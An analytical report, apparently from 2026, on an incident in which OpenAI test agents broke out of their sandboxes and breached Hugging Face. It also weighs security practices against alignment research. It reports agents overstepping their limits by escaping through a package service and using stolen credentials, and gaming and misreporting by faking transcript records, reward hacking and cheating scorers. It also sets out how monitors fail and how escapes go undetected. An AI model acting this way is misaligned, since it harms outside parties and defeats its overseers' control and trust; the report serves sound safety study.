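Sharing a password was a basic mistake, and the agents used that password to gain administrator rights in June. Removing it stopped agents from gaining those rights the same way, but did not prevent the second message board, which agents could write to with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Giving each agent its own identity would have helped more with tracing which agent did what. At Hugging Face, 14 accounts were open to attack because their credentials were in a public dataset.

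The network controls partly worked. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine running its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then bypassed them through the package service, which could make its own outside connections. OpenAI could have given each agent a fixed copy of the approved packages instead, which would have been less convenient but would have required no research. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment.

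Capable models strain patching more than any other ordinary security practice. OpenAI reported the June flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and within days agents were exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw that no company could have patched in advance. Leaving the known Linux flaw unpatched was a more ordinary lapse, but agents used that flaw only after the Hugging Face breach, against OpenAI's own systems.

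The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's central store and took control of one of the underlying machines.

OpenAI may have been lucky that the Hugging Face attack was not worse. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably shut the agents down. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

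### OpenAI's estimates and remedies

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI models to monitor agents' actions and their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. It estimates that this system would have caught the early activity and paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is OpenAI's own after-the-fact estimate. Its researchers had already studied the incident and improved their ability to find behaviour like it, so their tools ought to recognise it. A better test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that pages staff many times a night would have paged them before this breach too.

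The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had been in place on 27 June, it would have stopped the run, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule causes little disruption as long as false alarms are rare.

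OpenAI also tested the harness and system prompt that its customers get. The harness is identified as ChatGPT's in one passage of the technical report and as Codex's in another. In preliminary experiments, this setup could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, compared with the sparse prompts OpenAI uses to test research models. Codex's automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

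A 100-fold reduction for a few paragraphs of text and some existing software would be an extraordinary bargain. It might still not be enough for a test of this size. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of 20,000 agents attack infrastructure under the test settings, which makes 200 agents. A 100-fold cut leaves two on average. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is

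$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

One agent can find a way out and post it for the others, although the others would be less inclined to use it.

OpenAI also had a reason not to use the customer version: its filters block dangerous hacking, which is the ability the test measures. An instruction to stay inside the sandbox need not hide that ability, so OpenAI could probably have had some of the benefit anyway. But the agents already had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they put great effort into getting around those instructions.

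OpenAI's other remedies are mostly conventional security measures. It is running high-risk code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and building a tool to halt tests across the company. None of this requires a breakthrough, but some of it is expensive, since OpenAI had to rebuild compromised systems and now has people on call day and night. The monitoring also depends on earlier research into reading chains of thought.

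Outsiders have not confirmed that these remedies work, and METR's investigation did not cover them.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Its main evidence is that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden original and received full credit, which made the model more likely to cheat again. In another, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site had no option for this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, and training rewarded that as well.

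OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from training and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their task, and serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. OpenAI selected the runs and classified the behaviour itself, but the findings are unfavourable to the company.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

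One inexpensive part of the remedy is to check the test better, which would have removed some of the broken tasks and with them much of the agents' reason to cheat. However, checkers can't easily tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and a company most wants very hard tasks when testing its strongest model. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks may be impossible by the intended route. If this estimate is right, at least one model must have passed some of these tasks by another route, because it passed 78% of all tasks.

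Customers also give agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file. An agent should report that it cannot do the task, even if it trained on a flawed test. Getting models to do this reliably is a problem for training and alignment research.

### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the other agents.

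The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. They joined in anyway because they expected the work to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues note one researcher's suggestion that teamwork training may have contributed, but investigating it was outside their remit.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they got the flag, so they looked for a way to fool that check. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the generated flags and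 received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

This makes the attack look less like theft and more like an enormous effort to solve a nonexistent problem. This is not reassuring, because people could not have predicted the attack from what the agents stood to gain.

The investigation also found that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked the record of some of their actions, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. Making the log uneditable does not prevent this, because the entry is already false when it is logged. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests whose setup steps were still visible, but the investigators could not rule out better ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors see, so its report and the investigation's may describe different records.

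Because the transcripts were so long, Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They say it made errors they did not catch for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another, and a monitor with the same tendency could fail to flag serious misbehaviour.

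### How far one case can be generalised

The breach shows that agents built on 2026 models could defeat a sandbox that a leading company considered secure, and could find unknown flaws faster than the company responded. It does not show how often this happens. It also cannot show whether well-run low-cost controls would have held, because OpenAI's were not well run. The agents lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have, so the breach is weak evidence about ordinary use.

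Other incidents give some evidence of how often such breaches happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, beyond the three that the company had already disclosed. In all four, a misconfiguration had left the models online, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access, and found no other case as serious.

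Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such behavior, so finding only four cases doesn't show that the problem is negligible. In the cyber test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had open internet access and took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate evidently depends heavily on the test and on what the agent can access.

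Ordinary network settings would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, and tighter limits on internet access would have prevented or limited AISI's. In a separate AISI test, which a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI reports no damage or leaks. These cases are stronger evidence for low-cost controls than OpenAI's is.

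After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests. It could resume most of its testing by about the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was probably the most disruptive of these measures, at least for an institute whose job is to test new models before release.

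Companies may also have had similar incidents that they never published, since even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold.

### Whether monitoring will keep working

OpenAI's strongest argument for its remedies depends on monitoring, which may become less effective as models improve. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. By December the institute had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

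*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more work without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

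AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The 16% figure is better for estimating how often an escape would happen. The 45% figure is better for judging the monitor, and is the relevant one for someone worried about a model that has stopped refusing.

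OpenAI's new monitoring system reads reasoning as well as actions, which should help. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The monitor that would have caught July's agents may therefore work less well on later models.

A monitor can also read a model's reasoning and still be misled, because it may accept the model's excuse for an attack and judge the attack harmless. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were not real, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies'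 models.

Newer models may also give monitors more to catch. In simulations with its cyber filters off, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. They are probably right over the long run, but the controls are still worth buying. In AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. A stronger sandbox forces an agent to take more complex actions to escape, which makes it easier to catch. Spending on network restrictions may therefore slow the decline in monitoring's effectiveness.

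Large groups of agents are also easier to detect than single ones. If a monitor catches one escape in ten and its misses are independent, it has about a 0.5% chance of missing all 50 agents in a group. The misses would not be independent if the agents shared a trick the monitor couldn't detect, and some of July's agents did share their methods. A single agent that leaves quietly and posts nothing would get past the same monitor nine times in ten. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, so funders have good reason to pay for planted escapes by both groups and single agents.

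## What the research bets have delivered

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because training had rewarded cheating, and no network rule can correct that. The research bets are attempts to fix the model itself or to help people supervise it. Companies now use some of this work, mostly modest offshoots of what researchers set out to build.

### Interpretability

The original ambition was to explain a model completely by breaking its calculations into parts that people could read like a program's source code. A developer could then look for a dishonest goal directly, without trusting what the model writes.

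The difficulty is that a single unit in a model usually responds to many unrelated things. The leading method for separating them was the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of "features". Ideally each feature stands for one idea, such as a bridge or a bug in code:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at some point, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern for feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for reproducing *x* badly and for using many features at once:

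$$\text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction and *λ* sets how heavily it pays for each feature. If this works, a researcher has only a few active features to read instead of thousands of numbers.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to use the features found by sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe, one of the simplest detectors, did better. It multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

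That was a disappointing result for a method that had taken up much of the field's effort. But a probe can find only what researchers already have labelled examples of, so an autoencoder may still help when they don't know what to look for. In another 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is probably the best demonstration that access to a model's internals and training data helps, though it tested only one planted fault.

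Many researchers have since turned to the approach that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes, which applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems and uses practice tasks to test whether the tools work. Besides probes, these tools include steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern inside the model to see how its behaviour changes.

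Some alignment researchers regret the turn toward practical methods. They argue that a principled understanding of how models think would let people know in advance that a safety method will work, whereas an engineer's fix may look fine until it fails. Defenders of the practical turn reply that most progress in most fields has come from engineering. That reply is reasonable as long as people can see failures and survive them, which is the condition Wentworth's Carol worried about.

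At least one company now uses interpretability to check models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, included analyses of the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that for Mythos 5.2 in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the tools' readings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect an internal state, such as a belief that this is a test, to something the model then does.

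Anthropic can learn things from these readings that the model's written answers may not reveal. It is harder to judge how accurate the readings are, because nobody knows the correct reading except in experiments where researchers planted something to find.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight usually uses AI systems to help people check models' work. If it works, developers could keep training models on tasks too hard for people to grade alone, without rewarding answers that merely look right.

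Debate has had some success. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue over questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without the debate. But the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having the text, and a judge who can't follow the argument even with the text is in a worse position.

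The strongest recent result concerns "weak-to-strong" training, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future system that knows more than they do. Researchers measure success as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{weak-to-strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

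*P*<sub>weak</sub> is the weak model's performance, *P*<sub>strong</sub> is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels, and *P*<sub>weak-to-strong</sub> is the strong model's performance when trained on the weak model's labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%. With the weak model's labels, the strong model would score 64.6% at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at a PGR of 0.97.

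In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. According to Claw Times, two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model in seven days, while nine Claude agents recovered 97% in five. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 hours of the agents' research, or $22 an hour.

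The method transferred better to a mathematics task, where it recovered 0.94 of the gap, than to a coding task, where it recovered 0.47, according to *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*. The agents also tried to game the experiment. One found that it could do well by guessing the most common answer to each mathematics problem, and another probed the scoring server for the correct labels.

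A more basic problem is that the agents found their method by trial and error, using scores that depended on correct labels. A company supervising a model that knows more than its staff has no such labels. It would have to pick a method that did well on problems people can check and hope it also works on the rest. The coding result suggests how much performance could be lost on those other problems. The experiments also don't cover the case people worry about most, in which the strong model has a reason to mislead its supervisor.

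Companies already use simple forms of AI-assisted oversight. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode also uses one model to check another's actions. No company has shown that it can reliably supervise work that its experts cannot check at all.

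### AI systems that do alignment research

The third bet aims to have safety work keep pace if AI speeds up everything else. The weak-to-strong experiment is also evidence for this bet, since AI agents did the research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help.

The larger test came in August, from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five Claude agents worked in parallel on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters:

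1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing the method it wanted to try.
2. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected it if general ability had clearly dropped.
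5. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that made no improvement on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains held on a further test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, these methods closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas.

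The comparison is not entirely fair to the human researchers. The 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours but no chance to see a result and try again. Each agent team's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods are scored with random error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 8 points better than it is. That is too little to explain the 65-point difference on deception, but the agents' ability to iterate may explain much of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods that agents find.

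An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. Training 150 small models for half an hour each would add $300, assuming $4 per chip-hour. At these prices, fixing a measurable fault in a small model is close to a low-cost measure.

But it also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The check on general ability missed these drops because it could only detect ones larger than about 11 to 13 points. A company would not want to sell a model that had become that much worse.

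In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after all of Anthropic's alignment training. This experiment is closer to what companies would need, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same automated audit that produced the 65%, so the gap between the two versions of Opus 4.8 may be larger in ordinary use.

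The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer, and none of those reached the top three. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and these agents did not try very hard to hide it.

Somebody had already worked out how to measure each of the ten failures. Much of alignment research is deciding what to measure, or which idea deserves a year's work, and AI models are much worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the best model was barely distinguishable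 from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Where no test can score the results, people would have to judge them. A laboratory could have thousands of cheap agents producing safety ideas but only a few people able to tell which are good. Reviewing would become the expensive part, as it does with a monitor that raises too many alarms.

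### Mathematical guarantees

The fourth bet is attractive because a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, which no amount of testing can do.

The best existing guarantees are for ordinary software. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification says. The project took around 20 person-years. Researchers have also proved some properties of neural networks, the kind of program that AI models are. The networks in a 2017 example were experimental collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, each with 300 artificial neurons. Leading models are many millions of times larger, and nobody has proved anything comparable about their behavior.

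The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to get around this. It aims to prove things about an AI's plans without explaining the model itself. People write a mathematical description of the part of the world the AI will affect, such as an electricity grid, and specify what counts as safe. The AI must then supply a proof that its plan keeps the chance of an unsafe outcome below a set limit. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof before letting the plan run.

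So far, the programme has mainly produced theory and tools for writing such descriptions. It has not produced a guarantee for a general-purpose model operating in the open world. Its design suits settings that people can describe precisely.

AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. If AI can do the same for software, a proof about a sandbox might soon cost thousands of dollars instead of taking 20 person-years of work. That part of the research bet would then become a low-cost measure.

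What does not get cheaper so easily is describing the world correctly. The overall risk is limited by

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

where *ε* is the proved limit on the chance of harm if the description is right, and *δ* is the chance that the description leaves out something that matters. With *ε* at one in a million and *δ* at 1%, the guarantee is worth about 1%, and a proof a thousand times as strong would hardly change that. OpenAI's sandboxes in July show what *δ* looks like in practice. Someone could have proved that they had no direct internet connection, and the proof would have been correct. The agents got out through the package service.

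### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

The most impressive recent figure for safer behaviour comes from a test of whether agents stay in their sandboxes. In deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside them in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

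*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains how Anthropic runs tests of this kind. Siren gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something outside it that would help finish the task. It includes 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may say the task is urgent, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or allow it to. A second, sturdier sandbox surrounds the first.

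Siren counts how often models reach outside, how often they use what they find there, and how often this is "misaligned use", meaning they had no reasonable claim to permission. Most of the improvement is in misaligned use. The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

| Models | Misaligned use | With three extra measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 0.1% |
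| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | 0% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% | 0% |

A company can add the extra measures in the last column without retraining the model. The first is a few sentences in the system prompt that describe the sandbox and its limits, and tell the model to stop and report if it lacks a permission. The second is a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and the third is auto mode.

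The first row is the most useful for a funder. On this test, the low-cost measures reduced misaligned use more than the research did. Retraining brought it down from 25.8% to about 1% over several model releases, while the three low-cost measures brought it down to 0.1% in the old model without retraining. The text alone cut reaching outside by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, and left about 2% or less in the newest models.

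That comparison somewhat favors the low-cost measures. Anthropic used Siren to tune auto mode, so auto mode should do well on it. Zero cases in about 1,700 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.2%. Written instructions work only when they are accurate and the model follows them. The instructions in Anthropic's four break-ins were wrong about internet access, and July's agents worked around clear instructions.

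One large advantage of retraining is that its effects stay with the model. A customer who writes a careless system prompt and switches off auto mode still gets the retrained model, which misbehaves about 1% of the time.

杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the retraining worked, but that its researchers suspect the examples of good conduct added to the fine-tuning data and the practice tasks that taught models to respect limits. If they are right, the credit belongs to ordinary alignment research, which consists of trying things and measuring the results. There is no sign that the improvement came from reading the model's internals, debate or proofs. A funder could fairly count it as a success for research, but not for most of the four bets.

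A safer model may also be more capable, which can offset the gain in safety. Anthropic warns that better-aligned models do not necessarily mean less risk, since more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. According to Anthropic, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

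### Whether the models knew

A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Mythos 5.2's outputs included suspicions of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it thinks it is being tested, which happens in a share *a* of scenarios, and misbehaves at a rate *r* in the others. The measured rate is then

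$$m = (1-a)\,r$$

For suspicion to explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%, with *r* still at 39%, *a* would have to be 92%.

In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness of being tested, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. If the same share applied in the sandbox test, *r* would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. But a sandbox with a convenient hole may look more like a test than the audit's scenarios did, so the share could be higher there.

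The best direct evidence on how much such awareness changes behaviour comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). It tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In one task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time. Adding one line at the start, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut this to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

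This suggests that knowing about a test can cut misbehaviour about fivefold. Even in the worst case for awareness, where the model recognised every sandbox scenario as a test, misbehaving five times as often otherwise would put the true figure at about 15%, still a large improvement on 39%. But the fivefold ratio comes from one task and one kind of misconduct, and peralice, who had spent only a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative.

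peralice also noticed something that a score would have missed. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a whole set of such tasks, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, and at first some of the cases marked as cheating looked like mistakes by the grader. In fact the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that were different from those in its code.

The improvement is probably real but smaller than the drop from 39% to 3.1% implies. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these releases in detail, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the model's risk from misalignment is low.

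cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often the model suspects a test but gives almost no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour. Anthropic could narrow this uncertainty by repeating an earlier experiment. In 2025, its researchers used steering to weaken the internal patterns for "this is a test" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour rose somewhat. Doing the same in Siren and publishing the result would provide more information about Mythos 5.2 than lowering its score by another percentage point. It would also be a practical use of interpretability, since no other method can do it.

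### Two discoveries that became cheap

Safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, were a research project not long ago. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) still lists them as a line of research, whose aim is to prevent harm even if the model underneath has weaknesses. Anthropic's version, which it published in early 2025 as Constitutional Classifiers, works like this:

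1. Staff write a list, in plain language, of what people may and may not ask about. A recipe for mustard is fine, and one for mustard gas is not.
2. A language model turns the list into a large number of example questions and answers, with many disguises and translations.
3. The company trains small models on these examples. One screens requests, and another reads each answer as it appears and can cut it off.

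In Anthropic's tests, its filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They refused only an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, but they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would spend another $237 million.

A year later Anthropic had brought the extra computing down to about 1%, or $10 million for the same company. It used a linear probe, the same simple tool that had beaten sparse autoencoders. The probe reads the internal state that the model computes anyway, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. Developers of the biology filter saved money in the same way by first running a blocklist, which needs little computing.

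The filters now allow Anthropic to sell its most capable model to everyone. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and Pogorelec reports that the company says its safeguards are just as strong. Fewer blocks could also mean a looser filter, so outside jailbreak tests of both versions would be useful. The computing is now cheap, but the staff who handle exemptions and complaints are expensive.

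The other discovery is inoculation prompting, the change to training instructions that Karnofsky admires. It addresses the way reward hacking can lead to other misbehavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks. The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on safety research code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

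The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns something about itself as well as the task. Instructions that permitted the cheating cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost constantly during training. In a related experiment summarised by Anthropic, a model trained on examples of cheating, along with instructions that asked for it, did not learn to cheat under normal instructions.

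Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude. Like the models in the experiments on mixing clean and tainted data, an inoculated model may still behave badly when given the permissive instruction, and ordinary tests, which leave that instruction out, will not catch this. A developer should at least test the finished model with the training instructions as well as the normal ones.

Both cases support funding research together with the work of putting it into practice. The low-cost measures would not exist without the research, and the research would have gone unused if engineers had not built the filters into products. Use also improved the research, because a working service exposed problems with refusals of harmless requests and the cost of computing, which the second version was designed to fix.

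The two successes are weaker evidence for research in general, because they were chosen for having succeeded. Years of work on sparse autoencoders have led to much less that companies use. Nobody seems to have made a fair count, which would include every project that ended with a paper and no product. In both cases, researchers could also tell within months whether the work was succeeding, and they were working on faults that people could already measure. That supports the well-scoped projects Karnofsky recommends, but it is little evidence of whether full explanations of models, or proofs about them, will ever produce useful results.

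Who paid for the research also matters to an outside funder, because a company that can save $227 million a year by making its filter cheaper will do that work without a grant. The company has less reason to adapt the filter for rivals, or to search its own models for habits that inoculation may have hidden and publish the results.

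## Comparing the two on one scale

Researchers have measured the practices and the research bets in different units. They count refused commands for a default setting, exam questions for a data filter and successful jailbreaks for a classifier. To compare the practices with the bets, a funder can ask experts to rate both on one scale, or estimate how much each dollar would reduce the same risk. Four recent studies collected expert ratings, but the experts in those studies didn't directly compare the practices with the research bets.

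### Whether experts expect the measures to work

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures AI developers could take. The experts rated how much they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public health such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination.

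Incident reporting, which the survey combined with sharing security information, did best, with between 70% and 91% of the experts agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. For filters on a model's inputs and outputs, the range was 51% to 84%. Identity checks on customers scored relatively low, and 9% of the experts thought such checks were not yet technically feasible, the highest figure for any measure.

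These percentages show how many experts expect a measure to help, but not how much. Suppose 90 out of 100 experts think one measure would cut a risk by 1%, and the other 10 expect no effect. Suppose 40 think a second measure would cut it by 10%, and the other 60 expect no effect. The first measure would score 90% in this kind of survey and the second only 40%, even though the average expected cut is 0.9% for the first and 4% for the second.

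Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Incident reporting has few of these advantages today, since the US guidance that covers near misses is voluntary. The survey did not fully account for costs. Its list included data curation but not interpretability, debate or mathematical proofs, so its results can't show that incident reporting is better value for money than research in those three areas.

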